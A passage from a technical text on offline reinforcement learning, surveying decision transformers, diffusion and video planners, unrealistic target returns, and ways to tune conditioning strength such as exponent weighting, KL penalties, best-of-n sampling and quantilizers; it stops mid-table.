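A return is only one way to summarize the rest of an attempt. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, describe conditioning on any statistic I(τ) of the remaining trajectory τ. The user asks for a value z, and the policy should produce trajectories with I(τ) as close to z as possible. In training, setting z to the recorded trajectory's own statistic makes the match exact, so behavior cloning can learn from every recorded attempt without solving the matching problem directly. This is the most general form of hindsight relabeling, and it has the same weakness in random environments.

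To build the statistic, Furuta and colleagues first choose a feature of each step, such as its reward or the robot's speed, and then a way to combine the features of all later steps. Different choices give different methods:

| Statistic of the future | Method | Example request for a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Last state | Goal-conditioned cloning | End at the harbor |
| Sum of rewards | Decision transformer | Deliver 42 parcels on time |
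| Histogram of a feature | Categorical decision transformer | Drive half the time at 30 km/h and half at 50 |
| Learned summary of the whole future | Bi-directional decision transformer | Drive like this recorded shift |

A histogram can specify a target more precisely than a sum can. Driving at 40 km/h all day has the same average speed as the mixture of 30 and 50, but a different histogram. The categorical version could match distributions absent from the training data, including, in some cases, artificial ones with two peaks. The bi-directional version uses a second transformer that processes the future in reverse order and compresses it into a summary. It imitated a single demonstration better than the other versions did.

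### Comparisons since 2023

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the decision transformer against CQL and ordinary cloning. CQL did better on locomotion tasks with rewards at every step, but the decision transformer did better when the whole return arrived at the end. Training the decision transformer on five times as much data raised its average Atari score by a factor of 2.5.

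That comparison did not include cloning only the best attempts, so *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) added it for the tasks with delayed or success-only rewards. On locomotion, a small network trained on the best 10% of attempts averaged 78.2 against the decision transformer's 75.4 and scored higher on seven of nine datasets. On two robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time against the decision transformer's 86%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the two methods are best regarded as tied. But the small network had half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

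Omori and colleagues argue that the result makes sense because a return that arrives only at the end does little more than mark which attempts were good. They conclude that the decision transformer is rarely preferable for robot tasks where the state is given directly as numbers. They did not test games played from screen images, where the original experiments showed the largest benefits from history and from keeping the poor attempts.

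Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, changed how the return enters the network. They point out that two successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so a sequence of returns-to-go contains the latest one plus the past rewards. In the standard mathematical model of a task, past rewards add nothing useful once the past observations and actions are known. The paper's version removes returns from the sequence and uses only the latest one, which rescales and shifts the transformer's output just before the action prediction.

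This raised the nine-dataset locomotion average from 75.0 to 82.6, although nearly half the total gain came from a single Hopper dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing redundant inputs, but when they hid the older returns and left the transformer otherwise unchanged, the average rose by only 0.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the return to rescale the network's signals. Srivastava and colleagues had found the same for commands in upside-down reinforcement learning.

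The improved version is competitive with current offline methods on locomotion. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports averages of 80.6 for CQL, 77.0 for implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions, and 83.3 for DHi, a sequence model without attention. A decision transformer guided by a value function, a component the original design avoided, has a higher average of 84.1.

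Sequence models have a clearer lead on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot hand does things like use a hammer or open a door. The plain decision transformer averaged 32.2 there, against 19.7 for implicit Q-learning and 15.6 for CQL. Wang and colleagues report 53.1 for their design, SlimDT, which merges the return into the state before the transformer processes it. They calculated that average using the best of eight variants for each dataset, and the best single variant averaged 48.3.

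A fixed context length also limits how far back the model can use information. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) tested this with a task in which a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. With a context of five steps and a gap of six, the plain decision transformer did no better than chance. Waide and Lieck's model adds a small memory network that keeps updating its weights while the policy acts, and it solved the task. In harder versions, it used information from 20 times as far back as its context reached and worked with waiting periods up to 1.7 times as long as those in training. On locomotion, where the current state contains everything the policy needs, its performance was not significantly different from that of the plain decision transformer.

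## Generating whole plans with diffusion and video models

A decision transformer chooses the next action without specifying what should happen afterwards. Other models first generate a stretch of the future, as a sequence of states or as a video, and then work out which actions would bring it about.

### Searching through predicted trajectories

The *Trajectory Transformer* appeared at about the same time as the decision transformer and uses a similar network. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained it to predict everything in a trajectory, including the states and rewards. A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so the method rounds each number to one of a fixed set of values and treats the result as a token. A step with 11 numbers for the state, 3 for the action and 1 for the reward takes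 15 tokens.

The model plans with *beam search*, a standard way of generating text that extends several partial sequences at once and keeps only the best few after each extension. To get high returns, Janner, Li and Levine rank partial plans by their predicted reward so far plus their predicted return-to-go. Ranking them by probability, as language models do, would imitate the recorded behavior. Suppose a courier's search has three partial plans and can keep two. The first is predicted to deliver three parcels early and nine later, the second two early and eight later, and the third five early and four later. The totals are 12, 10 and 9, so the search drops the third plan, even though it has the most early deliveries. The courier carries out the first action of the best plan, and the search starts again from the new state.

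Planners that search freely over actions often choose actions whose results the model predicts wrongly, much as Q-learning favors overestimated values. The Trajectory Transformer considers only steps that are likely under its own predictions, which keeps its plans close to the data. Its return-to-go predictions estimate the behavior policy's future rewards, so they can be too low for a better policy. They worked well enough in many tasks, but tasks with rare rewards benefited from a value function computed by dynamic programming. On the nine locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, about four points more than the decision transformer.

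### Planning by removing noise

A *diffusion model* generates data by gradually removing noise, as many image generators do. In training, a program takes a recorded example, adds a random amount of noise and has a network predict that noise. The amount ranges from barely noticeable to so much that almost nothing of the example remains. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes part of the noise that the network predicts, repeating this step many times, often 20 to 100. The result resembles the training data but usually doesn't copy any one example.

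Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied this method to trajectories. Their model, *Diffuser*, represents a plan as a table with one column per time step, and each column lists the numbers for that step's state and action. For a courier, the table would start as random positions all over the city and end as a route that a van could drive. Training minimizes

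‖ε − ε_θ(τᵢ, i)‖²,

where ε is the noise, τᵢ is a recorded trajectory with noise added at level i, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise.

Diffuser generates all the steps of a plan together, because the right first move can depend on where the plan has to end. In each round, the network adjusts every step using only the steps near it, so it takes many rounds to make the whole plan consistent. Adjusting steps locally also allows *stitching*, which means combining parts of different recorded trajectories into a better one that was never recorded. After training only on straight paths, Diffuser could generate V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed.

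A user can set a goal by *inpainting*, a term for filling in the missing part of an image. After every round, the program overwrites the first column with the current state and the last column with the goal, and the network fills in the steps between them.

For tasks with rewards, the aim is to sample plans from a reweighted distribution:

p(τ | high reward) ∝ p(τ) × exp(return of τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the plan τ under the diffusion model. Each extra point of return multiplies a plan's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. As with conditioning on success, the result depends on both how good a plan is and how common it was in the data. Diffuser approximates this distribution with a second network that predicts the return of a noisy plan. Each round moves the plan slightly along the gradient of that prediction, which is the direction that raises the predicted return fastest.

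The robot then carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Starting from pure noise each time is slow, so the program can add a little noise to the previous plan and then remove it. On one locomotion dataset, this took a tenth of the usual rounds, and performance dropped only slightly.

Diffuser had its largest advantage in Maze2D, where the only reward comes from reaching a goal location that can be hundreds of steps away. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and implicit Q-learning averaged 47.0. When the goal changed with every attempt, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while a version of implicit Q-learning adapted to changing goals scored 16.9. On locomotion tasks, where the robot earns rewards at every step, Diffuser's average of 77.5 was almost the same as CQL's 77.6.

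Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as a simulator inside a conventional planner, which proposes sequences of actions and checks their predicted results. That combination did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser works well because modeling and planning happen together, not because it predicts the results of actions more accurately.

### Two kinds of guidance

Diffuser's use of a gradient is an example of *classifier guidance*. The name comes from image generation, where a classifier estimates how likely a noisy image is to show, say, a dog, and its gradient pulls the image in that direction. If x is the noisy plan, y the desired outcome, ε(x) the predicted noise and σ the noise level, each round uses the adjusted prediction

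ε(x) − w σ ∇ log p(y | x).

The *guidance weight* w sets how strongly the condition pulls samples away from the unconditioned distribution.

*Classifier-free guidance* doesn't need a second network. During training, the program hides the outcome in a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. When generating, each round uses

ε(x) + w [ε(x, y) − ε(x)].

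A weight of 0 removes the outcome's effect, a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a higher weight exaggerates the effect.

With perfect networks, the two formulas would produce the same plans. A well-trained network's noise prediction equals −σ times the gradient of the log probability of x. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) equals log p(x | y) − log p(x) plus a term that doesn't depend on x. So the bracket in the second formula equals −σ ∇ log p(y | x), which is the adjustment in the first. In practice, the two kinds of guidance have different errors.

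### Planning states and inferring actions

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced *Decision Diffuser*, which uses classifier-free guidance and generates only states. It leaves out actions because they are often harder to generate. Some are discrete, and the forces at a robot's joints can change abruptly, while positions change smoothly. A separate *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from the first to the second. Both models train on the same recorded data.

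To choose an action, Decision Diffuser works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fix the most recent states, up to 20 of them, at the start of the plan.
2. Generate the states that follow, with guidance toward the highest return in the data, which the method rescales to 1.
3. Give the current state and the next planned state to the inverse dynamics model.
4. Carry out the action it predicts, and go back to step 1.

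Ajay and colleagues used guidance weights between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task. They also halved the variance of the random noise that the program adds back during each round, which favors more typical plans. On one Hopper dataset, halving the variance gave a score of 111.8, compared with 107.1 for the full variance and 104.3 for no added noise.

Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the locomotion datasets and 61 in Franka Kitchen, where CQL averaged 51. Another experiment tested the reason for leaving actions out of the generated plans. When a simulated arm pushed a block using smooth position commands, Decision Diffuser succeeded 88% of the time and a version that also generated actions succeeded 87%. When the arm used joint forces instead, the rates were 85% and 72%.

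Classifier-free guidance can also combine conditions by adding one bracketed term for each. In a simple navigation task, some recorded trajectories were labeled "ends inside the large circle" and others "ends outside the small circle". When Ajay and colleagues asked for both at once, 91% of the generated trajectories ended in the ring between the two circles. This works only if some trajectory can satisfy all the conditions. When none could, the model produced incoherent behavior.

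Generating a plan took 1.26 seconds per action with 100 rounds. Reusing the previous plan cut this to 0.48 seconds with no loss in performance, or to 0.06 seconds with a loss of less than 20%.

### Guiding one plan or choosing among many

A simpler way to get a good plan from a diffusion model is to generate many plans without guidance and pick the best. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared this method with both kinds of guidance in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, for which they trained and evaluated more than 6,000 models. Their program typically generates 50 plans and scores each one with a *critic*, a network trained to predict the recorded return.

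The table gives average scores for three groups of tasks from the earlier comparisons and for the Adroit robot hand. In the first three rows, each score comes from the setting that gave the method its best average, whether its plans covered every step or only one step in several.

| Tasks | One plan, no guidance | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Best of many plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
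| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Franka Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adroit | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

Choosing among many plans gave the best average in three of the four groups. In AntMaze, classifier-free guidance was worse than no guidance. Lu and colleagues suggest that one cause is the fixed target return, which creates the same mismatch as in reward-conditioned policies. They also found that always setting the target to the highest return in the data could produce unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tuned the target and the guidance weight for each task. Choosing among plans requires neither a target return nor a guidance weight, but it does require a critic and many more plans per decision.

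They attribute the exception, Franka Kitchen, to its data, most of which are far from optimal, while the two mazes have many nearly optimal attempts. This is plausible because a batch of 50 generated plans will almost always contain an excellent one if one plan in ten is excellent, but only about 5% of the time if one in a thousand is. Selection works only when the model already generates excellent plans fairly often, whereas guidance can make rare plans more common.

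Generating states and inferring the actions worked much better than generating both in AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, and about equally well in Maze2D. Planning only every few steps usually helped, because a plan with the same number of columns then reaches further ahead. In Maze2D, planning every 15th step instead of every step raised the average from 142.4 to 163.6. The effect was less consistent in AntMaze, where planning every fifth step lowered the average from 57.8 to 29.6 but planning every 25th raised it to 83.2.

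Whole plans were less useful for locomotion, where the best design in the study averaged 83.5. A *diffusion policy*, which generates only the next action and uses Q-learning to favor good ones, averaged 87.9. Lu and colleagues argue that running fast requires little planning ahead, unlike navigating a maze or completing several kitchen chores.

### Planning with video

All of these planners need numerical states, whose format differs from robot to robot. Video is a more general format, and there is far more of it. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed *UniPi*, which uses a video as the plan, in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. Given a text command and an image of the current scene, a diffusion model generates a video of the command being fulfilled, and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions between frames. The text takes the place of the target return.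 On three groups of new tasks in a simulated environment, UniPi completed 51.6%, 75.5% and 45.7% of the instructions.

A video model can also learn from recordings that contain no robot actions, because only the inverse dynamics model needs data showing which actions the robot took. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a reimplementation of UniPi trained first on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, and then on robot recordings.

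By 2026, researchers were adapting large, ready-made video generators into *world action models*, which predict future video and actions together. NVIDIA's *DreamZero* is a prominent example. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it from a model with 14 billion parameters that turns an image into a video. They split the prediction into the same two parts as UniPi:

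p(video, actions | past, command) = p(video | past, command) × p(actions | past, video)

UniPi uses separate networks for video and actions, while DreamZero trains one network to remove noise from both together. DreamZero generates 1.6 seconds of video and actions at a time, or 48 actions for the main robot. After the robot acts, real camera images replace the generated ones in the model's input, so errors in the video don't build up. The first version took 5.7 seconds to generate each stretch, too slow for continuous control. Faster hardware, parallel computation and a variant that needs only one round of noise removal reduced this to 0.15 seconds. In a table-clearing task, the one-round variant made 74% progress, compared with 83% when using four rounds.

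For the main robot, a mobile two-armed machine called AgiBot G1, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices. They then tested it in new places with new objects and compared it with vision-language-action models, which predict actions directly from images and a command without generating a video. The scores below give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

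| Robot and tasks | DreamZero | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot G1, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

The new tasks for AgiBot G1 included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero's lead is large, especially since the competing models had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. But partial credit makes the results look better than a count of finished tasks would. The Franka arm completed only 22.5% of its attempts at new tasks with DreamZero, and 12.5% with the competing model that completed the most.

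Ye and colleagues also gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, without recorded actions. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. Twenty minutes of video from another robot gave a similar result, 55.4%.

Performance depends heavily on the quality of the video model. After the same shortened training, a version with 5 billion parameters made 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, while the 14-billion version made 50%. The smaller model more often generated objects or movements that made no sense, which led to wrong actions. DreamZero still has trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimeter. Ye and colleagues point to early results from Cosmos Policy, another video model adapted for robot control in 2026, as a sign that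 such models may eventually handle millimeter tolerances.

### When the video is wrong

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the generated video. In two tests, the robot's actions matched the video well, but the video showed the wrong plan. In one, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The video showed it passing the marker from its left hand to its right, and it did exactly that. In the other, the Franka arm had to open an oven before handling some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, so the arm reached the oven with the bread in its gripper and got stuck.

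A video can also show the right result in a way that the robot can't reproduce. Training rewards a video model for generating footage that looks real, but a physically important mistake may be barely visible. A gap of a few pixels between a gripper and a cup hardly changes the image, but it determines whether the gripper can lift the cup. Images also reveal little about weight, friction or force, so a video of a robot lifting a full crate can look the same as a video of it lifting an empty one. A model trained on videos of people may generate finger movements that a two-pronged gripper can't make.

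Some events in a plausible video are outside the robot's control. If the command is to get a cup, a video in which somebody hands the robot the cup fulfills it, but the robot cannot ensure that this will happen. Models conditioned on high returns can be similarly optimistic about chance events.

The inverse dynamics model doesn't detect such problems. It outputs an action for any two frames, even if no action could lead from one to the other. If a cup jumps from the table to a shelf between two frames, the model still outputs an arm movement. Ajay and colleagues note that the model's predictions can also be wrong when successive states in a plan differ from those in the training data.

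Frequent replanning corrects small errors because each new video starts from the current camera image, but it doesn't help if the next video contains the same impossible step.

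## Asking for a return that the data do not contain

A target return can be unrealistic. For example, if the best shift in a courier firm's records delivered 48 parcels on time, a user can still ask the model for 60.

The training loss covers only recorded steps. None of them has a return of 60, so the model's output for 60 does not affect the loss. Two networks can agree on every recorded step, and so have the same loss, even if one drives the van very well when given 60 and the other drives it in circles. Bayes' rule is undefined for a return that never occurs in the data, so the output for 60 depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

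The same problem arises when a return appears in the data but never followed the current state. For example, a return-to-go of 30 is common at the start of a shift but never occurs ten minutes before the end. A target that is too high creates such combinations even if the van drives well. The two-layer network in *RvS* is especially prone to this problem because it takes as input the remaining return divided by the remaining time. If the target is 60 parcels in 480 minutes, this input starts at 0.125 parcels per minute. If the van delivers only 0.1 per minute, then after 470 minutes 13 parcels remain with 10 minutes left, and the input has risen to 1.3 per minute.

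Some unrecorded returns are possible and others are not. A van that holds 100 parcels can't deliver 500 without reloading, so the best response to that request is simply to deliver as many as possible. But 52 may be achievable by combining the best recorded morning with the best recorded afternoon. *Return coverage*, the probability that the training data contain the requested return, is zero in both cases, and the formal guarantees for these methods weaken as it falls. A list of past returns can't show which request is realistic. That takes knowledge of how the task works. (A recorded return can also be unrealistic if it depended on luck, which is a separate problem.)

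### Requested and achieved returns

To see how a model extrapolates, researchers run it with many different targets and plot the average achieved return against the requested one. These invented numbers show the typical shapes for a courier model whose best recorded shift has a return of 48:

| Shape of the curve | Asked for 30 | Asked for 45 | Asked for 60 | Asked for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
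| Tracking throughout | 30 | 45 | 60 | 100 |
| Tracking, then plateau | 30 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Tracking, then collapse | 30 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Insensitive | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

A model can match every requested return only if the task allows those returns. If a request is impossibly high, the best outcome is a plateau at the highest achievable return. A model whose behavior barely changes with the requested return may be good enough for a user who only wants a high return, but it is useless to someone who wants to choose between fast and cautious driving.

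### Why performance collapses

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the *RvS* network with a decision transformer on three datasets for Walker, the two-legged robot. With the medium and medium-expert data, RvS still performed well when asked for more than the best recorded return. With the medium-replay data, where most attempts have low returns, the performance of RvS dropped quickly once the target passed a point near the recorded maximum. The decision transformer's performance did not collapse on any of the three datasets.

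Nguyen and colleagues suspected that attention lets a transformer predict actions well from the states without using the return tokens. To test this, they combined the return and state at each step into a single token. The modified transformer's performance depended strongly on the target return and deteriorated quickly when the target was outside the data. The original design's robustness therefore seems to come partly from its weak response to the target. Changes that make a model follow the target more closely may also make it more fragile when the target is unrealistic.

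Their remedy has two parts. The first samples good attempts more often during training. It sorts the attempts into 20 groups by return and samples each group with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ),

where f is the group's share of the data, r is its average return and r* is the highest recorded return. The constant λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between r* and the 90th percentile of returns. Suppose 1% of courier shifts have a return of 48, the maximum, 40% have a return of 36, and the 90th percentile is 44, so that κ is 4. The first group's weight is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.05. Training now samples the 48-parcel shifts ten times as often as the 36-parcel shifts, instead of one-fortieth as often.

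The second part trains the model's response to returns absent from the data. It takes the top 5% of attempts, raises their returns by a random amount to at least the recorded maximum, and penalizes the model if it no longer predicts the recorded actions. The model thus learns to imitate the best attempts when asked for too high a return. In the locomotion experiments, the raised returns reached about 3,500 points above the maximum, so requests higher than that were still outside the training data.

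The tests used an expert's return as the target for every locomotion dataset. The *RvS* network's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%), and the decision transformer's rose from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). Both still trailed CQL. Emmons and colleagues had tuned the target to each task, and these tests did not, so some of the *RvS* network's gain only makes up for that difference.

The largest improvements were on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Trained on the medium-replay data, the unmodified network scored −0.4, slightly worse than random actions, and the full method scored 40.4. Trained on the medium data, the unmodified network scored 16.2. Reweighting alone lowered this to 4.0, while the penalty alone raised it to 40.7, so the penalty prevented the collapse.

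Capping every request at the highest recorded return would be simpler, but the cap can still be too high, and it rules out useful extrapolation. For the *RvS* network on Walker, the best target tested was the recorded maximum on two datasets but only 80% of it on the third. In the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, the improved network received a target five times the recorded maximum and achieved returns well above any in its data, although its scores were still far below a professional player's.

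### Models that barely respond

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) plotted these curves for the decision transformer and several of its variants, running each model 30 times per target. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the requested return. They also calculated an *alignment error*, the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores. This error was 29.2 for the decision transformer trained on HalfCheetah's medium data. A policy that scored 43 regardless of the target would have an error of about 30 on targets spread evenly from 0 to 100.

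That error partly reflects the data, though. A model that tracked every target up to 43 and then leveled off would still have an error of about 25, because more than half the targets are above 43. The medium-expert data allow a fairer test because they include expert-level attempts, and the decision transformer's error on them was 19.8.

The remedy, *Q-ALIGN DT*, adds a value function that estimates the return following each action. During training, the model predicts one action for the recorded return-to-go and another for a higher or lower one. The loss includes a penalty only when the higher return-to-go produces the action with the lower estimated value, and the penalty is proportional to the gap between the two values. Using only the order of the estimates makes the method less sensitive to errors in them.

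The value function must also estimate the value of good behavior, but much of the data is mediocre. The method therefore trains it on the actions that the model predicts for raised targets, and the value function and the model improve together. The averages below cover the nine locomotion datasets. QT and QCS are variants that train the model partly to choose actions with high estimated values.

| Method | Average score | Alignment error |
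|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS get high returns but follow requests worse than the plain decision transformer, because their training favors high-value actions even when the user asks for a low return. Q-ALIGN DT does better on both measures, with an error of only 1.2 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. Another variant, RADT, changes the attention layers to give the return more influence. It had lower errors than Q-ALIGN DT on two Hopper datasets.

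Yang and Zhang also added a small convolution layer that helps the network use the return. Removing it increased the average error from about 9 to 13 but barely affected the scores, so most of the improvement over the decision transformer comes from the new training method. In AntMaze, where rewards are rare, training a reliable value function took extra preparation.

In a further test, the model had to make HalfCheetah run at specified speeds, although its training data contained no such task. Yang and Zhang could control the speed only through the target return, which they set by linear interpolation from the desired speed. Q-ALIGN DT averaged a return of −142, compared with −765 for the decision transformer. MACAW, a method trained specifically on the speed task, averaged −122.

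### Letting the model propose a target

A cautious target does not fully solve the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model given too low a target may imitate mediocre attempts. Choosing a target is harder when one model has to handle many tasks with different scoring. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, where they trained a single model on 41 Atari games. They had the model predict the return before the action, then shifted that prediction upward.

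In their model, each step's observation comes first, followed by the return-to-go, the action and the reward. Training uses ordinary prediction of the returns, actions and rewards. When the model plays, it gives a probability to every whole-number return R from −20 to 100, and the program samples a target using

log P(R | expert, history) = log P(R | history) + κ (R + 20) / 120 + constant,

with κ set to 10. The last two terms come from assuming that the chance of expert play grows exponentially with the return. Each extra point multiplies a return's relative probability by about 1.09. Suppose the model gives a return of 40 a probability of 10%, 70 a probability of 2%, and 100 a probability of 0.001%. After the adjustment, 70 is 2.4 times as likely as 40, while 100 is still less than 1% as likely as 70. The program therefore favors high returns that the model considers plausible.

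The program samples a new target at every step, so the target can fall after a mistake that loses points. With a fixed initial target, the model would still be conditioned on the original return, even if that return had become impossible. Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the unadjusted prediction and using the highest, which worked about as well.

The largest, 200-million-parameter model reached 126% of human performance on a combined measure that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The training data scored 101% on the same measure. Lee and colleagues found that a transformer of the same size trained without returns did worse in 31 of the 41 games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 186, while the return-conditioned model scored 291. With a smaller model, they found that return conditioning on all the data worked better than cloning only the best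 10% of attempts. The 200-million-parameter result comes from a single training run, but five runs of a 40-million-parameter version scored similarly to one another.

The adjustment works only if the predicted returns are accurate, and Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) found in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* that the predictions often were not. In two games they examined closely, the program could request returns between 60 and 100 although the data contained none that high. Part of the problem was using the same exponential formula for every game.

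They replaced it with the fraction of recorded attempts with a given return that came from the last 10% of the learner's training, computed separately for each game. They also combined the model's predicted returns with the recorded frequencies, giving the records more weight where the two disagreed. Both changes together raised the combined score across 39 games from 1.35 to 1.73 times human performance without retraining. The new fraction alone raised it to 1.61, and the corrected predictions alone to 1.37. The full method improved scores by more than 10% in 14 games and worsened them by more than 10% in four. It assumes that late attempts are good, which is false if the learner never became competent at a game.

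### When the history becomes unfamiliar

Even with a realistic target, the rest of the input can become unrealistic. A decision transformer trains on histories from recorded attempts, but when it acts, its own choices produce the history. Small deviations can then accumulate until the last 20 steps no longer resemble anything in the data. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) call this *rollout context mismatch* in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, where a rollout is an attempt made by the trained model.

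They detected it with a network that predicts the next state from the history and the chosen action. They averaged its error over ten steps and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of these averages on held-out recorded data. On the medium Maze2D task, the average error with a plain decision transformer exceeded the threshold on 45% of steps, often for long stretches.

The method reduces the mismatch by shortening the history when necessary. At each step, the model proposes four actions, one each from the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The program discards the actions from any history length whose recent prediction error is above a threshold, and a value function chooses among the rest. If all four lengths exceed the threshold, the program uses only the last step.

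| Method on medium Maze2D | Score | Steps above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decision transformer | 8.7 | 45.2% |
| Improved model, full history | 56.3 | 30.1% |
| Improved model, cut to one step after an alarm | 58.2 | 11.5% |
| Improved model, value function chooses from all four | 60.1 | 28.7% |
| Improved model, alarm check first | 68.6 | 8.6% |

Most of the gain over the plain decision transformer comes from the improved model, which Gautam and colleagues trained with a value function and next-state prediction. Checking the history adds 8.5 points over choosing by value alone. Cutting the history to one step after every alarm reduces the mismatch almost as much but scores ten points lower, probably because it also discards useful information. With the check, each decision takes about four times as long as using the full history once. The check can't help much when the current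 state is unfamiliar, because a shorter history still contains that state.

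## How strongly to condition, and what more pressure does

Even with a realistic target, ordinary conditioning can choose the worse option. In the example of the parcel crossing town, it still sent 40% of vans down the worse road. A user who cares only about punctuality may want to weight success more heavily than Bayes' rule does.

### An exponent on the chance of success

One way to do this is to raise the chance of success to a power w:

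**π_w(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × P(success | s, a)^w**

A weight w of 0 gives behavior cloning, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. The ring road is six times as likely to succeed as the main road, so each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of taking the ring road by six.

| Weight w | Vans on the ring road | On-time trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
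| 3 | 98% | 59% |

As w grows, the policy approaches always taking the better road, at a rate that depends on the ratio between the success rates. In Russo's example, where two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, w must be about 110 for the policy to choose the better one 90% of the time.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* proves that no positive weight makes a policy worse than the recorded behavior, assuming exact advantages and exact sampling from the new policy. The theorem covers any policy that multiplies the behavior policy by a bounded, non-negative function of the advantage that never falls as the advantage rises. Such a function moves probability toward actions with higher advantages, so the average advantage in each state is at least zero. By a standard result, the expected return over the whole task is then at least as high as the behavior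 policy's.

The theorem compares each policy with the recorded behavior, so it doesn't imply that a weight of 3 beats a weight of 1. In the example of the two depot gates, raising the weight above 1 lowers the success rate, even with perfect estimates. Any positive weight makes the policy take the good exit behind the right gate, which always succeeds. But a higher weight sends more vans to the left gate, because it amplifies the gap between the recorded success rates of 50% for the left and 10% for the right. The overall success rate is 58% at a weight of 1, 52% at 2 and 50% at 3, all above the original 30%.

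### Reward with a penalty for leaving the records

The same family of policies solves a reward-maximization problem. Suppose a policy π earns a reward for likely success but pays a penalty for differing from the behavior policy:

E_π[log P(success | s, a)] − c × KL(π ‖ β)

The *KL divergence* in the second term is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the actions that π takes. For a single decision, π_w with w = 1/c maximizes this expression. Ordinary conditioning is the case c = 1, and halving c doubles the weight w.

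In the parcel example with c = 1, the recorded behavior scores −1.94 and always taking the ring road scores −2.12. The conditioned policy, which takes the ring road 60% of the time, scores −1.61, the highest possible. Always taking the ring road has a better reward term, but a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, is subtracted because it makes the ring road five times as likely as in the records.

The reward here is the logarithm of the chance of success, so only ratios between chances matter. An action that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.6% gets the same boost as one that raises it from 10% to 60%. If the reward is the advantage itself, the solution multiplies each action's probability by exp(advantage / c), so absolute differences matter.

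Developers often train a language model to maximize a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley showed that this amounts to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argued that the penalty is essential to the objective. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text and loses the original model's variety.

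### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Besides changing an exponent, we can adjust the pressure with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n actions from the behavior policy and takes the one with the highest estimated chance of success. A van takes the main road only if all n draws are the main road, so it takes the ring road with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, ranks actions by their estimated value and samples from the top fraction q of the behavior policy's probability. With q = 0.5 in the parcel example, the top half consists of the ring road's 20% and another 30% from the main road, so the quantilizer takes the ring road 40% of the time.

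| Method | Setting for about 60% ring road | Setting for about 90% | The most an action's probability can grow |
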